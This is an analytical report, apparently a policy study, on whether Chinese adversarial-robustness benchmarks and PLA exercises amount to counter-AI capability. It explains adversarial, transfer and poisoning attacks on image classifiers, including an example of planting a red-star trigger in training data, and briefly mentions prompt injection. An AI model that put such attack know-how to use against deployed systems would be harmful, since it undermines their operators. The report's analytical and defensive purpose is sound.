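A laboratory attacker sees the model's answer after every attempt. Starck and colleagues write that these answers let an attacker build a more reliable attack or steer the model towards a particular mistake. In the field, an attacker may lose a vehicle or an aircraft with each attempt, but an army that captured a drone could safely query its software many times. Starck and colleagues therefore recommend keeping close track of such equipment and limiting who can see its outputs.

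Without a captured enemy system to test, an army would find it hard to tell whether an attack had worked. If the enemy doesn't fire at a vehicle with an adversarial pattern, the pattern may have worked, but the enemy may also have had no aircraft overhead, or have seen the vehicle and decided to wait. If the enemy normally strikes one vehicle in five on a certain road, ten vehicles with a useless pattern would all get through about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). The army would have to send 14 vehicles through without a strike before the chance of that happening with a useless pattern fell below 5 per cent, and conditions on the road would have to stay the same throughout.

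With poisoning, an attacker would wait even longer to learn whether the attack had worked. Starck and colleagues imagine an army that paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, when it expects the enemy to be collecting training pictures, and leaves them off in war. If the enemy's model has learned to look for the star, it will miss the vehicles. The army doesn't need to know the model's parameters, and the method doesn't depend on fine detail that a distant camera would lose. But the enemy may also have pictures without stars, or may notice the trick and remove the stars from its data. The army would probably not find out until the fighting had begun.

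## Do Chinese robustness platforms measure defence or attack?

China's main robustness platforms mostly measure defence. Their headline scores show how often a model still gives the right answer under attack, but the same tests also produce figures an attacker could use. No public evidence shows that the PLA's writing on counter-AI operations influenced what the platforms measure.

### One test, several scores

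An attacker and a defender can run the same test but need different numbers from it. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. Attack A makes it mislabel 360 of those 900, and attack B makes it mislabel 300. Both attacks work on 210 of the images, so at least one works on 450.

The defender can't choose which attack the enemy will use, so an image is safe only if the model gets it right under both. The model does so for 450 of the 1,000 images, a robust accuracy of 45 per cent. Testing with A alone would give 54 per cent, which overstates the model's robustness. The 100 images that the model got wrong before any attack also count as failures, because a missed tank is a problem whether or not anyone altered the image.

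The attacker wants to know how well one particular attack works. Attack A makes the model misclassify 360 of the 900 images it had classified correctly, a success rate of 40 per cent. The other 100 images are excluded because the model had already misclassified them. This rate assumes that the attacker has the model. If the attacker shows the same altered images to a second model, which it has never seen and which also classified 900 of the originals correctly, A causes only 120 errors, a transfer success rate of 13 per cent. An army planning an attack usually needs the transfer rate.

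| Figure | Calculation | Result | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under A and B | 450 ÷ 1,000 | 45% | The defender |
| A's success rate on the known model | 360 ÷ 900 | 40% | An attacker with a copy of the model |
| A's transfer success | 120 ÷ 900 | 13% | An attacker without a copy |

Two models can have the same robust accuracy but very different attack success rates. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, an accurate model classifies 900 correctly but misclassifies 450 of those under attack, while a poor model classifies 500 correctly and misclassifies 50 of those under attack. Both have a robust accuracy of 45 per cent, but the attack succeeds 50 per cent of the time against the accurate model and 10 per cent of the time against the poor one, so a buyer who looked only at success rates would choose the worse model.

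Adding a third attack to the test can only lower a model's robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, so the defender learns more from a platform with many different attacks. The attacker benefits from the extra attack only if it beats attack A on models the attacker can't inspect. One would expect a platform designed for defence to pool its attacks and report the worst result, and one designed for offence to rank attacks by how well they transfer to other models.

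### Tsinghua's ARES

Dong's doctoral thesis at Tsinghua University, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (2021), described ARES (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety), open-source software for testing image classifiers. He and his colleagues had published the accompanying benchmark, a fixed set of 15 attacks and 16 models, in 2020. Only 12 of the attacks are distinct, because three methods appear in both the white-box and the transfer tests. Two of the models have no defence and serve as a comparison.

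Each test starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want the model to give any wrong label or a particular one. They may know everything about the model, nothing, only the probability it gives each class, or only its final label. One kind of limit applies to the change in each pixel, and another to the overall size of the change to the picture. Dong kept the limit per pixel at 8/255 of the brightness range on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, and at 16/255 on the larger photographs of ImageNet while varying how many steps or queries an attack could use.

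ARES calculates robust accuracy and success rate for each attack as in the worked example. But for attacks meant to produce a particular wrong label, Dong divides the number of successes by the total number of images. A 40 per cent success rate in the worked example would then mean 400 successful attacks instead of 360, so the two kinds of success rate aren't directly comparable.

Dong objected to the common practice of testing at a single budget. He plotted accuracy against the size of the change and against the number of steps or queries, and found that the curves for different defences sometimes cross. PGD-AT and TRADES, for example, both train a model on adversarial examples. Under white-box attack on CIFAR-10, TRADES was more accurate than PGD-AT at a budget of 0.05 of the brightness range but less accurate at 0.15. Someone who tested only one of these budgets could choose the wrong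 defence for an enemy who used the other.

Some defences hide the calculation that a white-box attack relies on, for example by compressing the picture first, but don't make the model more robust. The platform would otherwise have overrated these defences, so Dong had the attacks approximate the hidden calculation, or average over it where the defence adds random changes.

Random changes did help against query attacks, because random answers mislead an attacker who is searching for a harmful change. ARES allows these attacks up to 20,000 queries per image. No army could probe an enemy's air defences that often, so this result matters more to the owner of an online service than to an air-defence unit.

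The transfer results are more relevant to an army. On CIFAR-10, Dong used the TRADES model as the substitute for most of his transfer attacks, and methods that he and other researchers had designed to transfer better did no better than a basic one. On ImageNet, where the substitute was an ordinary network, they did much better than the basic method. He suggested that ImageNet's larger pictures let the basic method fit its attack too closely to the substitute.

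ARES leans towards defence, since Dong's thesis mainly plots the accuracy of defended models. Three of the thesis's four other technical chapters propose new attacks, including one that deceived Tencent's commercial face-verification service, and the fourth proposes a defence. Dong argues that finding a model's weaknesses is a step towards fixing them.

### Beihang's framework and RobustART

Guo, Bao and colleagues at Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing, thought that accuracy and success rates were inadequate measures of robustness. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021), they proposed 23 metrics and released a platform that calculates them. The current text must be a later revision, since it discusses RobustART, which appeared eight months after the original.

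Some of the metrics assess the test itself, for instance by measuring whether the test images activate enough of the network's neurons. Three measure how visible an alteration would be to a person. Others measure how confident the model is in its wrong answers, how well it performs on images with snow or blur, how far an input lies from the decision boundary, and how much a defence reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Only a defender has much reason to care about that loss of accuracy, and snow and blur aren't attacks.

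Researchers can easily confuse the two purposes. Guo and colleagues define "adversarial accuracy" by counting the images a model gets wrong under white-box attack, but the images it gets right under black-box attack. Their results evidently give the share it gets right in both cases, because a model without any defence scores 0.0 against the strongest attacks. Under the white-box definition, that score would mean the attacks never worked.

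Their ImageNet results show why an attacker and a defender can't use the same test. They attacked five versions of ResNet-50, first directly and then with images generated using a different network, Inception-v3. The figures below are for attacks that limit how much each pixel can change.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Right on unaltered images (%) | Right under white-box attack (%) | Right under transfer attack (%) |
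|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3 | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| PAT | 74.2 | 5.5 | 26.6 |
| TRADES | 40.6 | 4.4 | 37.8 |
| ALP | 56.2 | 0.4 | 55.7 |
| Denoising | 62.0 | 6.8 | 63.1 |

The undefended version ranked last under white-box attack but first under transfer attack. Guo and colleagues concluded that transfer attacks may be a poor indicator of robustness, especially on large collections of images. That is right for a defender, who has to assume that an enemy may one day obtain the model. But for an attacker without the model, the transfer results are the useful ones, and they are discouraging. The undefended version lost about 14 per cent of its right answers (11.7 ÷ 82.3), assuming the attack corrected none of its mistakes. The denoising version did slightly better on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones.

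These transfer figures come from one substitute network and one type of attack. The newer methods that Wang, Ge and colleagues tested in 2026 transferred far better than basic ones, so 14 per cent is not an upper limit. PAT, a version trained on adversarial examples, lost nearly two thirds of its correct answers in the same test.

In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) studied which network designs and training methods make a model more robust, a question that suits a developer. The team, which shares several members with the framework's, compared 49 published designs under the same training conditions, along with about 1,200 networks generated by a computer search. They used nine attacks, each with three limits on how much it could change the image. For attacks with a cap per pixel, the limits were 0.5, 2 and 8 brightness steps out of 255.

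RobustART scores a model against a single attack as 1 minus the attack's success rate. For all the attacks together it reports "worst-case attack robustness", which is what a defender needs. If it counts success in the usual way, over only the images that the model first got right, the model in the worked example would score 1 − 450 ÷ 900 = 50 per cent instead of 45. The poor model, which got only 500 images right and lost 50 of them, would score 90 per cent. Readers therefore have to look at ordinary accuracy as well.

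A network's worst-case score can be much lower than its score against a single attack. WideResNet-101 scored 36.6 per cent against PGD, a standard attack, at the smallest budget. Its worst-case score, apparently at the same budget, was 9.6 per cent. An attacker using only PGD would have succeeded about 63 per cent of the time, but a defender would have to account for the roughly 90 per cent of images that at least one attack could make the network misclassify.

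The choice of attack and budget also changed the rankings, as in ARES. ViT, a transformer network, beat the older ResNet design under AutoAttack, a strong combination of four attacks, but lost to it under a simple one-step attack. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend testing with more varied attacks and disturbances. Their tests included ordinary image noise and the small differences that arise when software decodes or resizes a picture. No enemy causes those differences, so a platform meant only for offence would have little use for them.

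RobustART also reports how defensive training affects accuracy on unaltered images. Training on adversarial examples cut ResNet-50's accuracy on these images from 76.3 to 57.8 per cent, but cut that of one version of ViT only from 66.6 to 60.1. Training on a mix of ordinary and adversarial images instead raised that ViT's accuracy to 70.0 per cent and its worst-case score at the smallest budget from 22.3 to 51.7. At the largest budget, its worst-case score was still only 7.6.

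The most useful part of RobustART for an attacker is a chart of how well attacks built on each network work against the others. Attacks usually work better against networks from the same design family than against those from other families. An attacker who knew only that the enemy used a conventional image network could therefore build the attack on a similar one. A developer can use the same chart to avoid designs that resemble popular public ones. The chart covers only a one-step attack at the largest perturbation budget, and stronger methods might produce a different pattern.

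### RealAI's RealSafe

RealSafe is a commercial product of RealAI, a company founded by Tsinghua researchers. According to Defense One, it automatically builds test cases designed to fool a model and checks how well the model withstands them. This description fits almost any robustness platform, and it isn't clear from it whether a customer receives a robust accuracy, an attack success rate or both.

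RealSafe is also the name of a benchmark in the research literature. Tang and colleagues say it has 15 attacks and 16 defences, the same numbers as ARES, so it is very probably ARES under an earlier name. The RealSafe product shares a name and a university with the benchmark, but it may not use the same attacks, budgets or formulas, so results from ARES shouldn't be treated as results from the product.

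Defense One claims that RealSafe and similar commercial tools, though marketed as defence, also improve the skills needed to attack an opponent's algorithms. This is plausible, because an engineer who spends months attacking a company's models learns which attacks work. But the article gives no example of anyone using RealSafe against a foreign system, and any security test could improve the same skills.

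### What do the platforms leave out?

None of the three research platforms included a physical attack in their 2020 and 2021 versions. The Tsinghua team has since released newer versions of ARES, so the table describes only the design in the thesis.

| Platform | What the attacker knows | Limits on the change | Transfer test | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | Everything, nothing, class probabilities or the final label | A range, plotted as a curve; 8 or 16 steps per pixel when fixed | Yes, usually from one substitute | None |
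| Framework by Guo and colleagues | Everything, nothing or the model's answers | Three ways of measuring the size of a change | Yes, from Inception-v3 | None; simulated snow and blur |
| RobustART | Everything or nothing | Three per attack type; 0.5, 2 or 8 steps per pixel | Yes, between many designs | None; collections of noisy and difficult images |

Dong omitted attacks that use adversarial objects in the real world because he didn't think they could measure robustness reliably. Researchers had made such objects work, but others found the results hard to reproduce under different conditions. He left these attacks to future work, together with data poisoning and model theft. The platforms therefore tested only a small part of what PLA authors propose to do to an enemy's AI.

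The platforms' limits on how much an attack can change an image don't suit a battlefield either. They cap changes at 8 or 16 steps to keep them too small to notice, but an army may not care whether its pattern is noticeable. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 60 steps, and a printed roof panel has no such cap. All three platforms also tested classifiers rather than the detectors that a reconnaissance drone needs.

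Chinese researchers criticise this kind of testing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, reviewed research on how AI systems withstand disturbance and recover from it. They found that most evaluations rely on measures such as accuracy and attack success rate, which suit only a laboratory and capture a single aspect of resilience. They concluded that the field lacks a standard way to test AI under realistic conditions. Their criticism applies to both ARES and RobustART, although they don't single out either platform.

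Li and colleagues divide resilience into four parts: coping with noise, resisting attacks, recovering from damage, and learning from the experience. Researchers have concentrated on the first two and done much less on recovery. Recovery speed would matter in war. If two armies' models both had a robust accuracy of 45 per cent, but one could be repaired in an hour and the other took a month, the enemy would gain far more from the same attack on the second.

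The review recommends simulated environments that combine attacks with bad data, equipment failures and sudden changes in conditions. The simulations should include opponents who adapt to the defence, and should measure how long a system takes to recover and how much computing power the defence uses. Li and colleagues suggest finance, medicine, transport and industrial control as settings. They mention "cognitive confrontation" (认知对抗), a term Chinese military writers also use, as a field with persistent attackers, but propose no battlefield test.

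### Did the PLA's offensive writing influence the platforms?

Kang and Li's article on counter-AI operations could not have influenced the original versions of ARES or RobustART. It appeared in May 2025, about five years after the ARES benchmark and almost four years after RobustART. When the Tsinghua and Beihang teams designed their platforms, PLA Daily had printed little more on the subject than phrases about contests between algorithms. Later PLA writing could still have influenced newer versions, and military customers could have made unpublished requests.

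Researchers' affiliations provide some evidence of military links, but not of influence. Academics from Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences reviewed and examined Dong's thesis. The RobustART team included researchers from the Chinese companies SenseTime and JD, and from Berkeley, Johns Hopkins and Oxford. They were probably not all knowingly working on a Chinese plan to attack American AI.

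Beihang is the more suggestive case, because it is one of seven Chinese universities with especially close ties to the defence industry. One of the framework's ten authors belongs to Beihang's Institute of Unmanned System and another to the National Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation. Guo and colleagues don't say who runs that laboratory, and both drones and simulation have civilian uses. Even a clearly military affiliation wouldn't show that the framework was meant for attack, since armed forces also have to protect their own AI.

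A grant from a military body would be stronger evidence than an address, but Dong mentions none in his acknowledgements. He thanks Tsinghua's computer science department for scholarships, and Microsoft Research Asia, Baidu and ByteDance for financial support. This money supported him as a student and doesn't show who paid for the laboratory where he worked.

The stated uses are mostly civilian. Dong lists the armed forces among the fields that use AI, and names military tasks, finance and driverless cars as risky uses that adversarial training can protect. Searching for military words can mislead, because his bibliography includes a book on weapons allocation that researchers in this field cite for a mathematical theorem about finding the worst case.

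Guo and colleagues come closest to stating an offensive purpose. They write that their metrics can help people design attacks as well as defences, but in context they mean research attacks on public models. They hope better measurement will end a cycle in which someone proposes a defence and someone else soon breaks it.

Citations reveal little about whether ideas moved from the laboratories to the military or the other way. The platform papers discuss earlier work in computer science. Kang and Li use no footnotes, so they could have read every paper on ARES without citing any. The vocabulary suggests that ideas moved from the laboratories to the military. The 2024 study of soft kills that Defense One describes lists adversarial attacks and backdoors, terms that computer scientists had been using for years.

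The platforms' design is the best available evidence of whether offensive aims influenced them, and it suggests they did not. An officer who wanted to attack foreign AI would presumably have asked for physical patterns, detectors, pictures of military equipment, and a ranking of attacks by how well they transfer to other models. ARES tested transfer as one of four levels of attacker knowledge but included none of the other items. RobustART's main score combines all the attacks into a worst case, which helps a defender more than an attacker.

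The evidence therefore doesn't show that offensive PLA writing influenced these platforms, but it can't rule out influence that left no public record. A contract that specified the metrics would be good evidence of it, as would a military version that scored patterns against foreign drone software. The "algorithm confrontation" contest the National University of Defense Technology helped to organise may be a better place to look, because a military institution could choose the targets and scoring there.

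### Why else would a platform include attacks?

Nobody can yet calculate exactly how robust a large network is, so researchers estimate it by attacking the network. Weak attacks make a network look more robust than it is. Dong describes an early defence that trained models against one-step attacks but failed against other methods. A reliable defensive score therefore requires the strongest attacks available, so a platform full of powerful attacks is no evidence of an offensive purpose.

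Academic convention explains most of the remaining choices. Dong admits that many real threats fall outside the usual mathematical limits on how much an attack may change an input, but adopts the limits because they are easy to understand and most other researchers use them. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are standard because a team that tested on private pictures couldn't compare its results with anyone else's. Foreign platforms such as CleverHans and Foolbox offered collections of attacks before ARES did, and Dong complained that they didn't include enough methods or publish comparisons.

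Civilian safety rules are a weak explanation for the platforms' design, because China's best-known AI rules, on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, took effect in 2022 and 2023, after the research teams had designed their platforms. Technical standards are a more likely explanation. The framework's paper lists the China Electronics Standardization Institute as an affiliation for two of its authors, and a standards body needs tests that different companies can repeat. The safety rules may also have increased demand for products like RealSafe, since a company that has to show its AI is safe may pay for a test, but that would affect sales more than the choice of metrics in a 2020 paper.

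Convention and the need to use attacks to test robustness are enough to explain what the platforms measure. Nothing in the published designs requires a military explanation.

### How does DARPA's GARD compare?

The Pentagon has funded similar work. In 2019 its research agency, DARPA, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop defences against adversarial attacks and better ways to test those defences. Defense One lists GARD among the programmes the United States can build on in its response to the PLA.

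GARD's researchers needed attacks for the same reason as the Chinese teams. If a military sponsor and a library of attacks were enough to make a programme offensive, GARD would fit that description better than ARES. Anything American engineers learned from GARD about the weaknesses of their own models could also help them attack Chinese ones, so Defense One's argument about RealSafe applies to both countries.

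The American programme paid more attention to physical attacks. Its public resources include APRICOT, a collection of more than a thousand photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. Developers can use it to test whether a detector still works when distance, angle and light change. The Chinese platforms of 2020 and 2021 didn't test this. In this respect the American programme was closer to what an attacker would need, although its stated aim was defensive.

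Chinese and American researchers use some of the same software. RobustART, Tang and colleagues' platform from a university close to China's defence industry, relies partly on existing libraries, including Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. IBM researchers created the toolbox, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped fund its development through GARD.

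## Has the PLA put counter-AI operations into practice?

The PLA trains with decoys and false signatures, and in one exercise these reportedly misled a mock enemy that used AI to help choose its targets. No public evidence shows that any PLA unit has the equipment or the orders to attack an enemy's AI model itself, for example by poisoning its training data or by putting a computed pattern designed to fool it on a vehicle.

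Some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others. Newspaper essays are the weakest, because anyone can propose an idea in one. A product on sale shows that a company expects to find buyers, who may not be the PLA. A procurement request shows that some part of the PLA was willing to spend money. An exercise shows that soldiers have tried an idea, though under conditions their superiors chose. The strongest evidence would be a known unit that has the right equipment and trains regularly, or a device that an opponent had captured in war.

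### Products on sale

Chinese companies sell most of what an army needs to deceive sensors. Defense One lists nets, inflatable radar vehicles, and Huaqin Technology camouflage meant to hide a vehicle from radar, infrared and ordinary cameras at the same time. Chengdu M&S Electronics sells radar decoy rounds and equipment that generates false targets. Balu Electronics sells simulators of communications jamming, though a buyer could use these only to train its own radio operators.

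Most of the software on sale protects language models. Tencent Cloud runs a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and Qi'anxin sells GPT-Guard, which monitors a model's inputs and outputs for tampering. Such tools address dangers like prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Being able to block prompt injection doesn't show that a company can fool a drone's image-recognition software, and neither does RealAI's RealSafe.

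Marketing material is poor evidence of what a product can do, because the seller has no reason to mention failed tests. It also doesn't show that the PLA has bought the product.

At least some Chinese decoys have reached a battlefield. According to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), which draws on an investigation by The Telegraph, Russia uses Chinese-made replicas of fighter aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems against Ukraine. One manufacturer, Gauss, trades under several names and may be the JX Gauss in Defense One's article. Manufacturers claim that some models imitate the heat and radio signatures of real equipment, and they also sell fake hangars that give off heat as if something were inside. Russia wants Ukraine to spend time checking each target and to waste precision weapons. This shows that Russia's army found the products worth using in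 war, but it is not evidence that the PLA has used them. El Español does not report how often the decoys work or whether they have fooled software.

### What the PLA asked companies to build

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined what the PLA has tried to buy. The three researchers, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They describe none for a tool to attack an enemy's AI model. They also give no counts by task, because many requests were vague or covered several tasks at once. The requests closest to the subject are these:

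| What the PLA asked for | How it relates to deceiving AI |
|---|---|
| Software for "de-camouflaging" hidden people | Defeats an enemy's deception |
| Help for missiles in telling targets from background clutter | Makes the PLA's own targeting harder to confuse |
| Face recognition with "anti-spoofing features" | Protects an AI model from deception |
| Four deepfake-detection models and three sets of test data | Protects people, and possibly software, from faked pictures and video |
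| AI tools to detect cyber backdoors | Protects computer networks |
| A cyber-defence platform with "network deception" | Deceives intruders on a network |
| A library of algorithms for interfering with communications | Could cut an enemy's AI off from its data |

The request for anti-spoofing is the clearest case of protecting a model. Spoofing a face-recognition camera means fooling it with something like a photograph or a mask, which is a physical attack on an AI system. But the request appears among others for equipment such as number-plate readers and perimeter alarms, so the PLA was probably thinking of intruders at the gate of a base. The request about backdoors refers to cyber backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer or network. Probasco and colleagues don't mention the other kind, hidden behaviour in a trained model.

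The absence of requests for tools to attack AI models is only modest evidence that the PLA doesn't want them. The researchers had no access to classified documents, and a plan to corrupt American training data would presumably be secret. However, the PLA did publish surprisingly specific requests on other sensitive subjects, including satellite targeting and cyber operations. The study also describes themes across about 9,000 requests, so it could have passed over a category with only nine. It covers only AI-related purchases, which would exclude decoys such as inflatable guns, and its coverage ends five months before PLA Daily set out its scheme for attacking data, algorithms and computing power.

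Even a request for a tool for attacking enemy AI wouldn't show that the PLA had received one that worked. Many of the contracts were small and gave the supplier only three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues couldn't tell which contracts led to anything the PLA adopted. Other researchers can't easily check their interpretation of the requests, because the requests are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually.

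Most of the requests that the study describes are for AI to support the PLA's surveillance and decision-making. The PLA wanted software to find submarines in sonar data, track ships by combining data from several sensors, and calculate satellite orbits. The researchers recommend that the United States invest in deceiving these systems. On this evidence, the PLA is at least as likely to be the target of counter-AI operations as to conduct them.

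### The decoy guns at Zhurihe

The best evidence that the PLA has practised deceiving AI is Defense One's account of a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training base in Inner Mongolia. The PLA has long trained against mock enemies. *The Evolution of the PLA's Red-Blue Exercises* (Logan, 2017) describes the "Stride" series, large exercises built around such confrontations. In Chinese exercises, Red normally represents the PLA and Blue the enemy.

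Blue fired on what looked like Red's artillery and seemed to destroy it in waves. When Blue's guns began to move to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers called a halt and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. Red's commander explained that he had set out decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue had wasted its fire on them, and its shots had shown Red where its guns were. Radar can trace a shell's path back to the gun that fired it, so a decoy that draws fire can help an army destroy the enemy's artillery as well as protect its own.

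Defense One reports that the decoys tricked Blue's sensors and its "AI-assisted targeting". Whether this was a counter-AI operation depends on what the software did, which the article doesn't describe. If it searched images for guns, it presumably mistook the decoys for real ones. If it ranked targets that people had already identified, or chose which gun would fire at each target, it could have worked correctly on a list that already included decoys.

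Even if the software did label decoys as guns, human analysts might have made the same mistake. The exercise controllers could have tested this by giving the same images to the software and to analysts working without it. Suppose Red sets out 20 decoys and the software labels 18 of them as guns. If the analysts mislabel 17, the decoys are good and Blue's use of AI hardly matters. If the analysts mislabel only 5, Red has found a weakness in the software. Defense One gives no figures of this kind.

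Defense One also doesn't date the exercise or name the units, and it relies on the winning commander's explanation of how he won. Both sides belonged to the PLA, so Red may have known which sensors and software Blue was using, and it would know less about an American brigade's.

American soldiers have used much the same trick. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes an exercise in which a brigade of the US Army's 10th Mountain Division set up inflatable guns and transmitters that sent out false radio signals. The opponents attacked and gave away their positions. The ruse works on any enemy that mistakes the decoys for real guns and fires at them, whether or not it uses AI.

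### Pilots and fake targets

The other exercise that Defense One describes was defensive, training pilots to see through an enemy's deception. In August 2023, an Air Force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills in unmasking targets. The pilots sorted the decoys from the real targets themselves, and Defense One doesn't mention a recognition program that the decoys might have fooled.

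In the same month, Global Times, citing Chinese state television, described similar training by an Air Force regiment in the Western Theater Command that flies the GJ-2 armed drone. In an exercise in the deserts of north-west China, its operators had to find, identify, locate and attack several targets in one flight. The report doesn't mention decoys or AI, and Defense One doesn't name its regiment, so the two reports may describe different units. If they describe the same one, the decoy drill could have spread widely, because the GJ-2 regiment also trains people for other drone units.

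Defense One presents the August 2023 drone drill as a sign that the PLA is already acting on its ideas about counter-AI warfare. It also cites air-defence training against very low-flying aircraft, a problem that Chinese studies treat as a contest between decoys and AI-aided recognition, and a 2024 study of how an unmanned underwater vehicle could detect and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. The drill and the underwater study are about recognising real targets despite an enemy's tricks, a problem air defenders also face. These efforts, like PLA Daily's advice to train commanders to overrule faulty AI, are sensible preparations for an enemy that uses deception, but they don't show the PLA attacking anyone's AI. The drill also took place 21 months before PLA Daily published its three-part scheme, so it can't have been applying that scheme.

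A unit that practises spotting decoys learns what gives them away and could plausibly use that knowledge to make better ones, but Defense One reports no case of a unit doing so.

### Is there a unit for this?

No public source identifies a PLA unit whose job is to attack enemy AI, although existing forces could do parts of the work. The Strategic Support Force used to develop the PLA's electronic, cyber, psychological and space capabilities. Bresnick (2024) notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA has reorganised it into an Information Support Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Aerospace Force. Hackers could try to reach an enemy's training data, and a unit that can jam a satellite link can already cut off a drone that depends on a distant data centre.

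A unit can jam a data link without knowing that there is an AI model at the other end. To deceive the model, the unit would need specialists who study foreign systems, a collection of captured or copied software, and somewhere to test deceptive patterns against that software. Any of these would be much better evidence of a counter-AI capability than another decoy exercise, but an army would have good reason to keep all of them secret.

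### Reasons to doubt the PLA's ability

Chinese experts report problems that would make the more technical attacks difficult. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. The experts worried about collecting and managing military data, making advanced sensors, and keeping communications open during intense fighting. They also thought the PLA's standards and testing were too weak, and that AI systems might not be trustworthy enough to use in war.

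These are obstacles to using AI, but some would also hinder attacks on enemy AI. Scarce data makes it harder to build a substitute for the enemy's model. Without rigorous testing, the PLA won't know whether a pattern that works in the laboratory still works on a moving vehicle in the rain.

The shortage of data affects the PLA's own research. In *ST1.0*, 吴, 连 and colleagues at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy trained three types of detector to find tanks in drone pictures, using computer-generated images because real combat images are scarce. They tested the detectors on a public collection of pictures and on images from the war in Ukraine. Average precision fell as the test images came closer to real combat, and the best scores were 54.5 per cent on one set and 42.3 per cent on the other. Better simulated images improved the results considerably. Still, an army developing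 camouflage against one of these detectors would be using a poor substitute for a model trained on plentiful real pictures.

Takagi, a Japanese colonel, reviewed about 370 PLA Daily articles from 2023 for a journal of the American National Defense University and found that 132 discussed intelligentization. He counted 40 on decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing people's thinking and 10 on understanding the battlefield. Attacking enemy AI isn't one of these four main topics, but he was counting uses of AI, so he might have left out an article on camouflage. The concerns he reports about deception are that the enemy's camouflage would mix false data with true, and that the PLA's own AI would learn from both.

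Takagi thinks the PLA is betting that future AI will create new forms of war in which today's problems no longer matter. He compares this to the 1920s theory that bombers alone could win a war, which failed partly because defenders developed radar and better anti-aircraft guns. He warns that the PLA may be overestimating AI, as the theory's supporters overestimated bombers.

In a more recent RAND review, published in March 2026, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, most of them in academic journals linked to the PLA. They found that the main interests were faster kill chains and better logistics. PLA Daily alone printed one or two articles a month on using AI in kill chains, or roughly 20 to 40 over the period. Kang and Li's article on counter-AI operations was unusual by comparison. PLA authors discussed problems including scarce data, inadequate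 algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI.

None of these studies measures what the PLA can do. Wang and colleagues warn that academic journals may not reflect practice in the field, and Bresnick points out that even authors inside the PLA may not know about its latest systems. The articles he read are also at least four years old, and Chinese AI has improved quickly since. Censorship, on the other hand, could make the PLA look more capable than it is. An officer who criticises the PLA in print risks his career, so the published complaints may leave out the worst problems.

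### Decoys need no advanced AI

Most of these weaknesses would not stop the PLA from using decoys and jamming. Ukraine did well enough with decoys made from simple materials. *Ukraine is using a ghost army of fake HIMARS* (Slayton, 2022) describes how Ukraine built replicas of American rocket launchers to make Russia waste ammunition. El Español reports that some of the Chinese aircraft replicas cost only a few hundred dollars.

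At such prices, a decoy can be worth making even if it nearly always fails. If a replica costs $500 and an enemy missile costs $100,000, the replica pays for itself on average as long as it has more than a 1 in 200 chance of drawing a missile. This calculation excludes the cost of transport and of the soldiers who set the replica up. If the enemy attacks with a $500 drone, the replica has to draw fire every time to break even. It may still be useful if it makes the enemy reveal a gun, as at Zhurihe.

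Evidence from the war in Ukraine shows that deception works on people, but the evidence that it works on AI is much weaker. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, an article in War on the Rocks, describes an episode from January 2025, when its author was working in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. The author faked a radio call for help from a trench that the Russians might have captured. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out to search it, with a third person who was apparently their prisoner. The call had fooled the Russians and shown the Ukrainians who held the trench. The author now runs a company that makes decoys and believes that false signatures could mislead automated classifiers too, but calls this "my proposal, not an observed result", despite having a commercial reason to claim more.

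The PLA could therefore probably make an AI-equipped enemy waste ammunition and time, even if it couldn't poison the enemy's training data or plant a backdoor.

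## What changes when a machine is the one deceived?

An army deceives a commander with a false story that the commander is ready to believe, but it deceives a model with an input that either resembles what the model learned to classify as a target or no longer resembles it. An army that uses AI can be deceived in both ways, because a person still has to decide what to do with the model's output.

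### One decoy, three observers

Suppose an army sets four inflatable guns in a field, puts a heater in each, and lets an enemy drone photograph them.

An analyst who studies the picture brings expectations to it. She knows that an artillery brigade is somewhere in the region and that the field is within range of a bridge her own side needs, so guns there make sense. Classical deception exploits such expectations. The Allies' false preparations opposite Calais in 1944 succeeded partly because German commanders already expected a landing there. But expectations can also expose a decoy. If no track leads into the field, or the guns stay silent through three days of fighting, the analyst may become suspicious, and making the decoys look more realistic won't remove her doubt.

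A detector that receives only the picture responds only to the features it learned to link with guns. The missing track makes no difference unless tracks were among those features. The deceiver therefore has to reproduce the right features but doesn't need a plausible story about the enemy's plans. But rumours and planted documents won't make the detector report guns in an empty field.

The third observer is an analyst who opens the picture after the detector has drawn a box on it labelled "gun, 98%". She may treat the label as a second opinion that confirms her own, although both rest on the same picture. She may also look less carefully. If the detector has missed a real gun in another picture, she may never open that picture.

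### Copies, confidence and trust

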